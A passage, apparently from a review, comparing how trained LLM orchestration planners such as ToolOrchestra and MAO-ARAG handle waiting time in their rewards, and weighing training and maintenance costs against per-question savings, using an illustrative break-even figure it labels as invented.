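*ToolOrchestra*'s reward penalises waiting time directly, and MAO-ARAG's does so indirectly by penalising extra turns. The other trained planners lose no reward for making users wait. E³-Orch is one of these, although it finished faster than its rivals.

Training is an additional cost. *ToolOrchestra* used 16 high-end processors and also paid for calls to commercial models during training. If that had cost $10,000, a figure invented for illustration, the saving of 21 cents per question compared with GPT-5 with tools would recover it after about 48,000 questions. If the available models changed before then, the planner might need to be retrained at further cost. Qian and colleagues also point to the work of maintaining connections to several providers and tracing errors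 across them. They conclude that a single capable model may be the better choice for many applications.
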